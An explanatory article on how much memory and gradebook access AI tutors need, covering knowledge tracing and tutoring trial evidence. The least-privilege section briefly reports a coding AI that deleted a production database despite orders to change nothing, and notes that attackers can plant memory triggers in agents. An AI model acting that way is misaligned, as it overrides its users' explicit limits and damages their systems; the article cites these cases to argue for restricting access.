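# AI tutoring without memory of the student or access to the gradebook

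## What an AI tutor can remember and what it can change

An AI tutor is a program that helps a student with schoolwork in conversation. It runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and writes a reply. These tutors differ a good deal in how much information they have about the student and in what they can do besides talk. The simplest kind receives only the student's question. A more elaborate one also receives the student's past results, keeps its own notes from week to week and enters scores in the teacher's gradebook. Each addition might help the student learn, but it also puts privacy, the security of school records or the fairness of a grade at risk.

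### Where the memory is

A language model retains nothing between calls, where a call means sending it text once and getting text back. Training sets a very large number of values inside the model, and answering a pupil doesn't change them. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells programmers to send the full conversation every time. In the guide's example, a first message of "Hello, Claude" is 12 tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and companies charge for). The next request is 30 tokens because it contains the greeting, the model's reply and the new question. A programmer can also write earlier replies that the model never produced and send them as its own.

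Some newer features save the programmer from resending the whole conversation, but the model still has to process it. OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers so that an application sends only the latest message, but it still bills all the earlier text as input. Anthropic offers something similar in a test version. Its stored threads expire five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes them within an hour of their last use. The context window also limits how much text one request can involve. For gpt-4o, an older OpenAI model, the limit is 128,000 tokens for input and output combined. A program that draws on a year of a pupil's work may therefore have to select from it or summarise it.

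Memory that lasts for weeks works in the same way. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a study of AI agents (models that can also use tools), uses a very simple version. The experimenter wrapped stored text in tags and put it in a hidden message just before the question. The agent received that text with every request and could not modify it. So when a tutor greets a pupil with "last week you were working on fractions", a program saved a line about fractions last week and pasted it before today's conversation.

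An AI tutor's ability to act also depends on the software around it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that being able to describe an action in text doesn't give a system the ability to perform it. A tutor can write "I've given you 9 out of 10" without changing the gradebook. To let it change the grade, a developer has to connect the model to a tool, supply the credentials the gradebook requires, and run a program that executes the model's tool calls.

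### Five levels of access

For example, Tom, aged ten, is stuck on two-digit multiplication. He has written 47 × 36 = 423, but the right answer is 1,692. He multiplied 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplied 47 by 3 to get 141, and added the two. The 3 stands for 30, so his second row should have been 1,410.

With *question only* access, the model gets Tom's message and the tutor's standing instructions. If Tom includes his working, the tutor can find the missing zero, point out that 423 is much too small because 50 × 40 is 2,000, and ask what the 3 in 36 stands for. But when Tom answers "thirty", a strictly question-only tutor receives just that word, with no sign of what it refers to.

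*Same-session* access fixes that, because the software resends the conversation so far. The tutor can accept Tom's answer of "thirty", ask for 47 × 30, and follow up with a new problem such as 58 × 24. If Tom writes 348, he has made the same mistake again (232 + 116). The tutor has both attempts, so it can stop giving hints and try a rectangle cut into four parts. A tutor with question-only or same-session access is a *stateless tutor*. It receives only the current question and conversation and keeps nothing when the session ends, so it will have no record of Tom the next day.

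A *read-only learner record* gives the tutor data that a platform or school keeps about a student's earlier work, such as attempts, scores and skills mastered. Suppose the record shows that Tom got nine out of ten problems right when multiplying by a single digit, but one out of six when multiplying by tens. The tutor can skip the times tables and start with 47 × 30. The tutor might instead get a learner model, which is an estimate, computed from the record, of which skills Tom has mastered. One way to produce this estimate is knowledge tracing, which updates it after each answer. The tutor cannot change the record or the model. If Tom's sister did those six problems on his account, he can say so and the tutor can allow for it that afternoon, but the record stays wrong until somebody with the authority corrects it.

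With *tutor-written memory*, the AI writes notes about Tom and reads them in later sessions. It might save that he drops the zero in the second row and that the rectangle helped. Such notes are appealing because a list of right and wrong answers would probably show the first fact only indirectly and the second not at all. The notes can also be wrong. The tutor may record a typing slip as a misunderstanding and return to it every week. Tom may claim that his teacher lets him have the answers, and a note of that claim could still affect lessons in March. *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) divides the upkeep of such notes into keeping the stored content correct as things change and controlling which stored items may influence a particular answer. For Tom, the first job means retiring "drops the zero" once he has stopped doing it. The second might mean ignoring a note about his spelling during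 a maths lesson.

*Write access to progress records or grades* lets the AI change a record outside the conversation. The tutor could mark two-digit multiplication as mastered, after which the platform moves Tom on to long division. Or it could enter 8 out of 10 for his homework in the learning-management system (LMS), the software in which a school keeps courses, assignments and grades, such as Canvas or Google Classroom. This is commonly done through grade passback, the automatic transfer of a score from an outside tool into the LMS gradebook. If the tutor helps too much and then mistakes Tom's correct final answer for understanding, the error can end up on his report card without anybody having read the conversation, whereas the same error by a stateless tutor would spoil only one lesson.

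Designers of general AI agents make similar distinctions. *Agentao* (2026) describes a control program for such agents that has a read-only mode for inspection and search, a mode that allows controlled edits within one project, and a full-access mode that keeps checks on high-risk actions. Its planning mode refuses both memory writes and file writes. Grouping the two seems right for tutors as well, because a tutor that saves a memory is also writing, though only to notes that the AI itself will read.

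### Whether a record exists, who sees it and who can change it

People who ask whether a tutor "has memory" are often combining three questions: whether a record of the student exists, whether the AI can see it, and whether the AI can change it. The answers vary independently more often than this order suggests.

| Level of access | Does a record exist? | Does the AI see it? | Can the AI change it? |
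|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Perhaps, on the platform | No | No |
| Same session | Perhaps, on the platform | Only the current conversation | No |
| Read-only learner record | Yes | The part that the software sends | No |
| Tutor-written memory | Yes, at least the AI's notes | Its notes | Its notes |
| Write access to progress records or grades | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

A tutoring platform can keep a detailed record of a student even if the AI remembers nothing and can't change the record. Khan Academy's practice site tracked students' mastery of skills for years before the organisation added its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Ordinary code can check Tom's 423 against an answer key, lower his mastery estimate and pick his next problem, while the language model receives only the conversation about 47 × 36. The model's supplier may also keep a copy of the conversation. OpenAI saves responses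 for 30 days unless the developer switches this off, and its stored conversations have no 30-day limit. A school that chooses a stateless tutor for privacy still has to ask what the platform and the supplier store.

A system can be able to see data without being able to change it, or to change data without being able to see it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, treats unauthorized release and unauthorized modification of information as separate violations, and notes that an intruder can alter data without seeing it. In its airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may withhold the authority to print the whole passenger list. Similarly, a quiz tool can post Tom's score without access to any of his other grades.

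An AI tutor without write access to the gradebook can still affect a grade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* explains that an AI with read-only access to a database can't modify it directly, but may still change it indirectly if its outputs influence people or pass to software with wider permissions. If the tutor writes "Tom has mastered two-digit multiplication" and his teacher copies that into the gradebook, the AI has in effect set the grade. How well the teacher guards against this depends on whether she looks at Tom's work first.

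### Why the amount of access matters

The oldest argument for giving a tutor little access is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user of a computer system should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. A companion principle in their tutorial makes lack of access the default, so designers need a reason to grant it. On that view, anyone who wants the tutor to read Tom's history or write his grades has to justify it. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings that a design needs a careful look, rather than as absolute rules.

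*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, applies the idea to AI systems. It recommends restricting a system's affordances (the opportunities its surroundings give it to affect the world) and its permissions (what it is authorized to do) to what the task needs. For instance, an AI might have the technical access to read posts on a social media site but lack permission to publish any. The report also describes a coding system that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, which is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone to keep a tutor from changing the gradebook. The report is mainly about people losing control of much more powerful systems, and the high-stakes settings it lists are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. In tutoring, the case for least privilege rests mostly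 on more ordinary harms, such as leaked records and wrong marks.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends a default of "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence", partly because stored state creates failures that a stateless system cannot have. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives two examples: an attacker can plant a trigger in memory that sets off harmful behaviour later, and inconsistent stored material can confuse the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, names five properties that such agents should preserve, including that deletions carry through and that the system retains where its information came from. An agent that resets after each episode satisfies all five trivially. For example, if Tom's parents want the AI's notes on him erased, a stateless tutor has no notes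 to erase.

Other proposals go further and would keep AI systems from acting as agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the safest form of AI is strictly non-agentic, and *Keep The Future Human* expects "huge utility" from passive "oracles" and narrow systems. An oracle here is an AI that answers questions but isn't an agent. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* credits this usage to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

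Taken together, these recommendations suggest a rule for deployment: use AI where the job needs no lasting memory and no actions outside the conversation. Stix and colleagues concede that their restrictions reduce what a system can usefully do, and they expect growing economic pressure to loosen them, but how much usefulness the rule would sacrifice is an open question. Tutoring is a good place to measure the loss because it is a large and important use of language models, and most of it is talk, which a stateless system can supply. Yet a human tutor who forgot every pupil overnight would seem badly handicapped. Comparing AI tutors with and without memory and gradebook access would show how much, if anything, supporters of the rule are asking students to give up.

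Limiting a tutor's access leaves some problems unsolved. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that question-answering systems are strictly safer than general AIs, but warns that people can still fall for manipulation or become dependent on them. For example, Tom can let a tutor that only answers questions do all his multiplication.

### How trials measure learning

Researchers usually report learning gains as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average. They subtract the average score of students without the tutor from the average of those with it, then divide by the SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves a median student to about the 54th percentile. An education-research *rating scheme* converts an effect of 0.25 SD to the 60th. Random assignment gives the fairest comparison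 because a lottery decides who gets the tutor, so keener students don't collect in one group. An intent-to-treat analysis then compares students by assigned group, whether or not they used the tutor. If 30 of 100 students with access use it and gain 0.2 SD, while the other 70 gain nothing, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.06 SD. Counting only the 30 users would give a bigger number, but those students chose to use the tutor and might have learned more than the others even without it.

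## What a learner's history is for

Programmers built computer tutors for decades before language models existed, and they had to decide early on what a tutor should store about each student. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes these programs as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once for each task, such as a multi-step algebra problem, and mainly chooses the next one. The inner loop runs once for each step of a task, such as a line of the algebra, and gives feedback and hints. If Tom leaves out a zero while working out 47 × 36, the inner loop finds the mistake. The outer loop then determines whether he tries 58 × 24 or moves on to long division. Choosing the next problem or topic for a student is called sequencing.

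### Which loop needs the past

The inner loop needs little history. To mark a step, a tutor needs the problem and the step. To explain an error, it also needs to know what mistakes students commonly make, but nothing about Tom in particular. Tom's 423 equals 47 × 9, so even a tutor that saw only his final answer could suspect that he had treated both the 3 and the 6 as ones. VanLehn notes that programs that see only final answers can explain an error when only one mistake would produce that answer.

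Some hinting methods do use a student's history, but usually only the last few minutes of it. In contingent tutoring, a program adjusts its hints to how well the last ones worked. It might start with the second of five hints. If the student doesn't succeed until the fourth, the program starts with the third next time, and if the second hint works, it starts with the first. All of this requires access only to the current session. An older record becomes useful for withdrawing help as a student improves, for instance by delaying feedback to someone close to mastery so that he learns to check his own work.

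The outer loop is different. VanLehn lists four ways to run it, which need increasing amounts of information about the student:

- The student picks from a menu, as students did with a physics homework tutor, Andes. The tutor may need no assessment of him at all.
- The tutor follows a fixed sequence of tasks, and needs only a bookmark.
- In mastery learning, the tutor keeps the student on one unit until he has mastered it, and needs an estimate of his mastery of that unit.
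- In macroadaptation, the tutor keeps a separate estimate for each skill. It can then pick, say, a problem that uses many skills the student has mastered and two that he hasn't.

A trial in Taipei tested an algorithm that chose problems based on students' histories. All these methods except the menu need stored information to carry on from one session to the next. VanLehn calls this information the "student model" and describes it as "nothing more than a fancy grade book". The term covers both the learner record and any estimates computed from it.

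The language model doesn't need any of this if ordinary code runs the outer loop, and in many classrooms the teacher runs it. VanLehn says developers often make the mistake of building an elaborate outer loop that teachers can't use because the whole class has to move through the course together. If Tom's teacher assigns everyone the same ten problems, a tutor's estimate of what Tom should do next has little effect.

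### Estimating mastery from answers

Bayesian knowledge tracing is the classic way to estimate what a student knows from a record of their work. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes the use of knowledge tracing in a program that taught students to write code, with a separate estimate for each programming rule. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching materials, the Bayesian method is still the most widely used kind of knowledge tracing at scale.

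The method treats each skill as either mastered or not, and uses four numbers for it:

- the *prior*, $P(L)$: the probability that the student had mastered the skill before the first question;
- the *slip* rate, $s$: the chance that a student who has mastered it still answers wrongly;
- the *guess* rate, $g$: the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it answers correctly;
- the *learning rate*, $t$: the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it does so at this practice opportunity.

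After a correct answer, Bayes' rule compares how likely that answer was with mastery and without it:

$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(L)(1-s)}{P(L)(1-s) + (1-P(L))\,g}$$

After a wrong answer, the equivalent formula is:

$$P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P(L)\,s}{P(L)\,s + (1-P(L))(1-g)}$$

Either way, the program then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the practice:

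$$P(L)_{\text{next}} = P(L \mid \text{answer}) + (1 - P(L \mid \text{answer}))\,t$$

Suppose the prior is 0.4, slip is 0.1, guess is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. For the first correct answer, the top of the fraction is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the bottom is 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, which gives 0.75. Adding a tenth of the remaining 0.25 gives 0.775. Two more correct answers continue the climb:

| Correct answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' rule | After allowing for learning |
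|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Second | 0.775 | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| Third | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.989 |

If the tutor requires an estimate of 0.95 before it moves on, the second answer falls just short and the student needs a third. A tutor that keeps no record overnight must therefore ask about three questions per skill to recover an estimate that a record would have given it at once. For a topic that depends on four earlier skills, that is about twelve questions before the lesson starts. A student who has mastered all four skills gains least from these questions and may reasonably find them annoying.

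The order of the answers also matters. Tom's record showed one right answer out of six on multiplying by tens. With the same four numbers, the estimate for him is about 0.11 if the right answer came first and about 0.43 if it came last. If the record stores only "1/6", a tutor can't tell a lucky start from a recent breakthrough. VanLehn similarly points out that a success rate of 50% can come from two answers or from forty.

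Someone also has to decide which answers count. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, only the first attempt at each item matters, and programs usually treat a request for help as a wrong answer. This could cause trouble when a platform keeps the record but an AI tutors the student in a chat. If the student needs six hints to reach an answer and the platform's scoring code ignores the chat, the record will show that the student succeeded without help.

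### Mastery learning, spaced review and prerequisites

In mastery learning, a student keeps practising until such an estimate passes a threshold, then moves on. Students can take different amounts of time to reach the same standard. One correct answer isn't enough, partly because the student may have guessed and partly because new knowledge is fragile. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) assumed in their theory of skill learning that applying weak knowledge can produce slips and errors, so further practice still helps after a student has taken in a rule. The tutor needs the scored answers for the current unit, in order, or an up-to-date estimate computed from them. A stateless tutor can follow this rule within one sitting, but if Tom stops after two correct answers and comes back on Thursday, it has to start again.

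Spaced review means returning to a skill after a gap, because people forget, and they tend to remember longer when they spread practice over days than when they do the same practice in one sitting. A simple model of forgetting puts the chance of recall at $2^{-d/h}$, where $d$ is the number of days since the last practice and $h$ is the half-life, the days until that chance falls to one half. With a half-life of ten days, the chance falls to 80% after about 3.2 days, which might be a sensible time for a review. If a successful review doubles the half-life, the next one is due about 6.4 days later.

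Scheduling a review requires the date of the last practice, and a good schedule also needs the results of earlier reviews. Basic knowledge tracing, as in the equations above, has no term for forgetting, so an estimate of 0.99 in June is still 0.99 in September. But the AI doesn't have to store the dates itself. A platform can schedule the reviews, and a teacher who puts three problems from last month into every Friday quiz provides spaced review without keeping records on individual students. Trials have measured the gains from spaced review and adaptive practice.

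A prerequisite check tests whether the student has the earlier skills that a new topic relies on. The tutor needs a map of which skills depend on which others, which is part of the curriculum rather than the student's record. It also needs an estimate of how likely the student is to have mastered each earlier skill, based on a record or on new questions. VanLehn suggests that the chance of answering a test item correctly is roughly the product of the probabilities that the student has mastered each skill it requires. Two-digit multiplication requires multiplication by one digit, multiplication by tens and addition. If Tom's estimates for these are 0.95, 0.11 and 0.95, the product is about 0.10, so a page of these problems would mostly waste his time. The tutor can also use the separate estimates to decide where to start, probably with multiplication by tens, which it couldn't do from a single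 score for "multiplication".

### Asking again instead of remembering

The main argument against keeping a learner's history is that the tutor can ask the student questions instead. The figure of three questions depends heavily on the guess rate. A guess rate of 0.2 suits a multiple-choice question with five options, but a student is unlikely to guess that 47 × 36 is 1,692. If the guess rate for that problem is 0.02, one correct answer raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.97. One problem can also test several skills at once if the student shows their working.

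The working matters because a correct answer doesn't always show how the student got it. In one of VanLehn's examples, a student solves 3(x − 3) = 3 and writes only x = 4. He might have rearranged the equation, or he might have tried 1, 2, 3 and 4. A tutor that can hold a conversation can ask him how he did it, which is more useful than looking up his score from last month.

A student's current errors are usually the best evidence of what he needs now. Suppose Tom gets the partial products 282 and 1,410 right but adds them to get 1,592. His record suggests trouble with multiplying by tens, but his mistake here is in the addition. A tutor that relied on the record might explain multiplying by tens to him again. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) cites Galyardt and Goldin, who argued that recent observations are more informative about a student's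 knowledge than older ones.

Old records can also do harm, and the equations can be used to estimate roughly how much. If Tom's estimate is 0.11 but he learned the skill from his sister at the weekend, three correct answers raise it to 0.43, 0.80 and 0.95. A tutor with no record would need about as many correct answers. Overestimating what he knows is a worse error. If his estimate is 0.99 but he forgot the skill over the summer, three wrong answers in a row lower it to 0.92, 0.64 and 0.27, whereas an estimate that began at 0.4 would fall to 0.17 after the first. If the tutor never tests the skill because the estimate is so high, it will not detect the error at all. Designers can reduce this problem by lowering old estimates over time, but that again requires dates.

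Asking also has limits, because a question shows what Tom can do now but not when he last practised, whether he has failed at the same thing for five weeks, or which explanations his tutor has already tried. He could tell the tutor some of this, but ten-year-olds don't reliably remember such details. Not knowing about the five weeks of failure may be the most serious gap. Lee and colleagues mention research by Beck and Gong on "wheel-spinning", in which students continue to practise without improving. A stateless tutor couldn't distinguish each of those sessions from a first encounter with a difficult topic, so it would offer more practice. A dated record could show that practice isn't working and that Tom's teacher should try something else.

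### Starting points and learning rates

How much a tutor gains from history depends on how students differ. If they mainly differ in what they know at the start, a few questions should reveal most of it. If they also learn at very different speeds, a tutor would have to watch them for longer. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues looked for both kinds of difference in 27 datasets from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games, covering 1.3 million practice interactions by nearly 7,000 learners. Their statistical model gave each student a starting level and a learning rate, or improvement per practice opportunity.

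The typical student got about 65% right at the first opportunity and needed about seven opportunities to reach 80%. Starting levels varied a great deal. A student at the 25th percentile for starting level needed about 13 opportunities, while a student at the 75th needed about 4. Learning rates varied much less. A student at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed about 8 opportunities, and a student at the 75th about 7. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found a similar pattern in more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' initial knowledge varied widely, but their learning rate was nearly independent of their earlier math preparation.

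These results can support both sides. The gap of nine practice opportunities is a good reason to find out where each student starts, because any fixed amount of practice will bore some students and be too little for others. Starting in the right place helps a lot, but a tutor can find that place by asking a few questions, and having a record mostly just saves those questions. The small spread in learning rates also weakens the case for a long history, since a tutor that assumed the same rate for everybody wouldn't be far wrong.

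That last step is uncertain. Lee and colleagues refitted the same model to 26 of the datasets. In the 20 they could use to test the effect of keeping only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the spread of starting levels fell by a median of 1.5%, while the spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118%.

One likely reason is that learning curves flatten, so a straight line fitted to 5 attempts measures something different from one fitted to 300. Students also practise different amounts. In a mastery system, quick students finish early, and a few very long runs of practice can dominate the data. In one dataset, 16% of the student-and-skill combinations supplied 80% of the observations. Lee and colleagues leave open whether students really learn at very different speeds.

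In a larger replication, *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) used data from over 15,000 students of MATHia, a maths tutoring program made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. They again found that students' learning rates differed only slightly across six topics. But they used the same model on the same kind of data, so the objection from Lee and colleagues still applies and the question remains open. They also warn that the model needs more evaluation.

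Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that the measured learning rate excludes what students learned from the instruction before the practice questions. A student who understood the lesson at once therefore appears to have a high starting point rather than a fast learning rate. If he is right, some of the difference in starting points may come from a lesson taught an hour earlier. A tutor can find out what a student learned this morning by asking a question this afternoon, but not by reading last month's record.

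On this evidence, a record should help least with explaining the current problem and most with tasks that depend on time, such as scheduling reviews and noticing that a student has been stuck for weeks. Mastery and prerequisite checks fall in between, since a record mainly lets the tutor ask fewer questions. Neither loop includes two-way access to grades. VanLehn observes that instructors often don't want a tutoring system to assign course grades, because they would have to defend a grade if the student questioned it.

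The table below lists the minimum access an AI would need to do each job itself. When ordinary code or a teacher chooses the task, the AI needs only the question or the current session to help with it.

| Tutoring function | Information needed | Least access for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a step or explain an error | The problem and the student's work | Question only |
| Adjust hints to how well earlier ones worked | Hints and answers so far | Same session |
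| Check mastery or prerequisites by asking | Answers to a few new questions | Same session |
| Check mastery or prerequisites without asking | Earlier answers or estimates for each skill | Read-only learner record |
| Continue mastery learning on another day | Answers or an estimate for the unit | Read-only learner record |
| Schedule spaced review | Dates and results of past practice | Read-only learner record |
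| Notice weeks of practice without improvement | Dated attempts on the same skill | Read-only learner record |
| Return to an explanation that helped before | A note of what helped | Tutor-written memory, unless a person supplies the note |
| Update a mastery record | Scored answers and the help given | Write access, unless ordinary code does it |
| Enter a grade | The work and the marking rules | Write access, unless a teacher or ordinary code does it |

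## Experiments on adaptive practice without language models

Most experiments on human tutors and tutoring software that predate language models compare a complete programme with ordinary lessons, so their results combine the effects of extra teaching time, feedback, better problems and the information the tutor has about the student. Only a few vary that information while keeping the rest the same.

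### Human tutoring and Bloom's two sigma

A human tutor who sees the same student every week usually remembers something about them, so the measured effect of human tutoring includes any gain from remembering and gives a sense of what size of gain is plausible. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.288 SD, which moves a median student to about the 61st percentile. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.23 to 0.34. An earlier version of the review, *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, reported an average of 0.37. The trials varied whether students got a tutor, but not how much the tutor knew about them. Effects tended to be largest when tutors were teachers or classroom assistants and when sessions took place during school at least three days a week.

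The average effect of tutoring also falls as programmes grow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 trials and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among larger American programmes assessed with standardised tests, the effect was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. The larger programmes had more students per tutor and fewer sessions, which may explain part of the decline. If a large programme adds about 0.2 SD in total, the tutor's memory of the student probably adds much less.

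A much larger and better-known result comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984), which reported that the average tutored student scored two SDs ("sigma" is the symbol for the SD) above the average student in an ordinary class, and so ahead of 98% of that class. The evidence came from two of Bloom's doctoral students, Anania and Burke, who randomly assigned children to an ordinary class of about 30, a class of the same size that used mastery learning, or a tutor. The children studied probability or cartography for 11 periods over three weeks. In the mastery-learning classes, students took a short test, worked on what they had missed and took a second test. On average, they scored about one SD above the ordinary class.

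In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), von Hippel re-examined the two dissertations and found that the experiments were well designed, but that the tutored students received much more than a tutor. They also took the extra tests and did the corrective work, which Burke said gave them about an hour more instruction a week. Mastery learning without a tutor produced an effect of 1.1 SD, so von Hippel attributes about half of the two sigmas to testing and feedback. The tutors also had special training, and their sessions replaced class instead of adding to it.

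The tests were also narrow and covered topics the children had never studied. An older review that Education Next cites found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on tests the researchers wrote themselves, but by only 0.27 SD on standardised tests.

The choice of topic is probably the most important detail for judging the value of a student's history. Anania and Burke picked probability and cartography because both were new to the children, and they taught them for three weeks. Tutors had almost no earlier work in the subject to remember, so the two-sigma gain did not come from a long record.

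### Feedback on the current step

VanLehn compared human tutors with several kinds of software in a 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*. He sorted the software by how often it responds to the student:

- An answer-based tutor responds only to the final answer. It would tell Tom that 423 is wrong and perhaps offer a hint.
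- A step-based tutor responds to each line of working, so it would mark his second row, 141, as the mistake.
- A substep-based tutor also asks about the reasoning behind a step, as VanLehn (2012) illustrated in a talk with a student entering an equation. It might ask Tom what the 3 in 36 stands for.

The University of Pennsylvania course page *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* summarizes VanLehn's main results. Compared with no tutoring, answer-based tutors raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations, step-based tutors by 0.76 and human tutors by 0.79. VanLehn treated step-based and human tutors as equally effective and found no further gain from substep-based tutoring.

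His explanation is about how much thinking a student does between one response and the next. In lecture slides published by NECTEC (2011), he pointed out that a student who hears only that the final answer is wrong must search a long chain of reasoning for the mistake, and a hint may not lead all the way to the answer. After feedback on a single step, the student has only a short chain to check.

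A question-only tutor can give this kind of feedback if the student shows his working, so the gap of 0.45 SD between answer-based and step-based tutors is encouraging for a tutor without a record. But the averages come from different experiments, with different subjects and tests, and some step-based programs also used a student's history. *multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026) describes one family of such programs, Cognitive Tutors, which guide each step and also choose the next problem based on an estimate of the skills a student has mastered. It cites experiments in which both features contributed to learning. VanLehn's comparison suggests that feedback on the current step accounts for much of the gain, but the choice of problems may also have contributed.

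Most evaluations of tutoring software test the whole system. A school can use such a trial to decide whether to buy the program, but not to find out whether it would have worked as well without the student's record. Of the 66 studies Kulik and Fletcher reviewed in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2012), 45 evaluated whole systems and 21 evaluated components. In a 2016 version of the review, they also found that results depended heavily on the test, with larger gains on tests written locally than on standardised ones.

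### Tutors and teachers who know the student

In a 2015 study, Siler and VanLehn varied human tutors' familiarity with their students by letting some tutors keep the same student while others rotated. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reports that tutors who worked with one student for an extended period were no more effective than tutors who rotated and barely knew theirs. This is one study, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The result is still surprising, because the familiar tutors had every chance to learn a student's strengths, weaknesses and preferences.

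One possible reason is that tutors can quickly learn what they need to know about a student. VanLehn reports that they can often judge within a few minutes how much help a student needs. When tutors choose the problems themselves, they typically go from simple to difficult in a standard order and move on after two or three correct answers. Knowledge tracing needed about as many answers in the worked example above.

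Information about a student can help a tutor, depending on what kind it is. Wittwer and colleagues told human tutors which correct knowledge their students hadn't yet mastered, and the tutoring became more effective. Sleeman and colleagues gave tutors detailed diagnoses of students' misconceptions, but the tutors typically taught the same way and got no better results. So a note that a student can't yet multiply by tens might be more useful to a human tutor than a theory of why the student drops the zero. A language model might make better use of the theory, but these experiments didn't test that.

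Teachers can also identify missing skills with a new test. Bloom describes an experiment by another of his students, Leyton, with classes starting second-year algebra or French. Teachers took the final exam from the first-year course and selected the questions on skills needed for the new course. Two classes took this test and then relearned the skills they lacked, which took three or four hours in the first week. Two other classes spent the same time on a general review. On the first test of new material, after two weeks, the classes with targeted review scored about 0.7 SD higher. Both groups reviewed, so the difference was whether the review was based on what the students had got wrong. The experiment had only four classes and used a test close to the teaching, so the size of the effect is doubtful, but the method is relevant because it needed no record from the year before.

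Keeping a pupil with the same teacher for a second year is a longer version of the rotation experiment. Hill and Jones studied such pairings in North Carolina's elementary schools in *A Teacher Who Knows Me* (2018) and found small gains in test scores. The teacher's memory of the pupil's work is only one possible cause. The pupil also knows the teacher's routines, may like her more, and may have many of the same classmates. Schools also don't usually decide by lottery which pupils stay with a teacher. The gains are therefore better evidence for the value of continuity as a whole than for the value of giving a tutor the pupil's records.

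### Personalised review and personalised content

A dated record of a student's answers ought to help most with spaced review. Lindsey, Shroyer, Pashler and colleagues tested spaced review over a semester in a middle-school foreign-language course (*Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*, 2014). Their software gave equal time to three methods of review. The first concentrated on current material. The second brought back older material on the same schedule for everyone. The third used each student's past answers and a model of forgetting to choose what that student should see again.

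On a cumulative exam after the semester ended, students remembered material best if they had reviewed it on the personalised schedule, and second best if they had reviewed it on the uniform schedule. This is good evidence for keeping a record of each student, because the comparison between the two schedules separates the benefit of personal timing from that of spacing. It also shows that a school can get some of the gain without any individual data. Students mostly had to memorise the material, and a personal schedule may add less in subjects where later topics make them practise the earlier ones anyway.

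De Barros and Ganimian compared two versions of Mindspark, maths software used in Indian schools. One adjusted its content to the student, while the other supplied content for the student's official grade. Both groups used the software, so the difference between them wasn't simply access to a computer. Personalised content made no clear difference on average, but it helped the students who started furthest behind.

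This pattern makes sense because grade-level problems are mostly too hard for a student two years behind, while a student near grade level gets much the same work from either version. A school with a wide range of attainment can therefore gain more from personalised content than the average effect. Mindspark needs a student's level to personalise the content, but a short test at the start could provide a first estimate.

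### Whether the best hint depends on the student

A tutor might also use a student's history to decide what kind of help to give. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, using online science courses from the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit. When a student answers a question wrongly, the software shows one piece of help and asks the student to try again. The help may be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words, the removal of a wrong option or the first letter of the answer. Sometimes the software offers no help.

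For several months, the software chose at random which help to give, more than 23.8 million times for about one million students. The choice made a large difference. On one biology question about proteins in cell membranes, 31% of students got the second attempt right without help, compared with 77% of those shown a paragraph from the lesson. Among students given hints written by human experts, 69% got it right with one hint but only 26% with another.

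Schmucker and colleagues then used two kinds of bandit, a method that learns from past results which of several options works best. The simpler kind, a multi-armed bandit, finds the help that works best on average for each question and shows it to everyone. They compared it with randomly chosen help in a live test of more than 166,000 practice sessions. In biology, success on the second attempt rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions in which students reached the target of ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. The gain came from the records of earlier students, and the only information the software needed about the current student was that he had got the question wrong. A stateless tutor could therefore use the same list of best hints.

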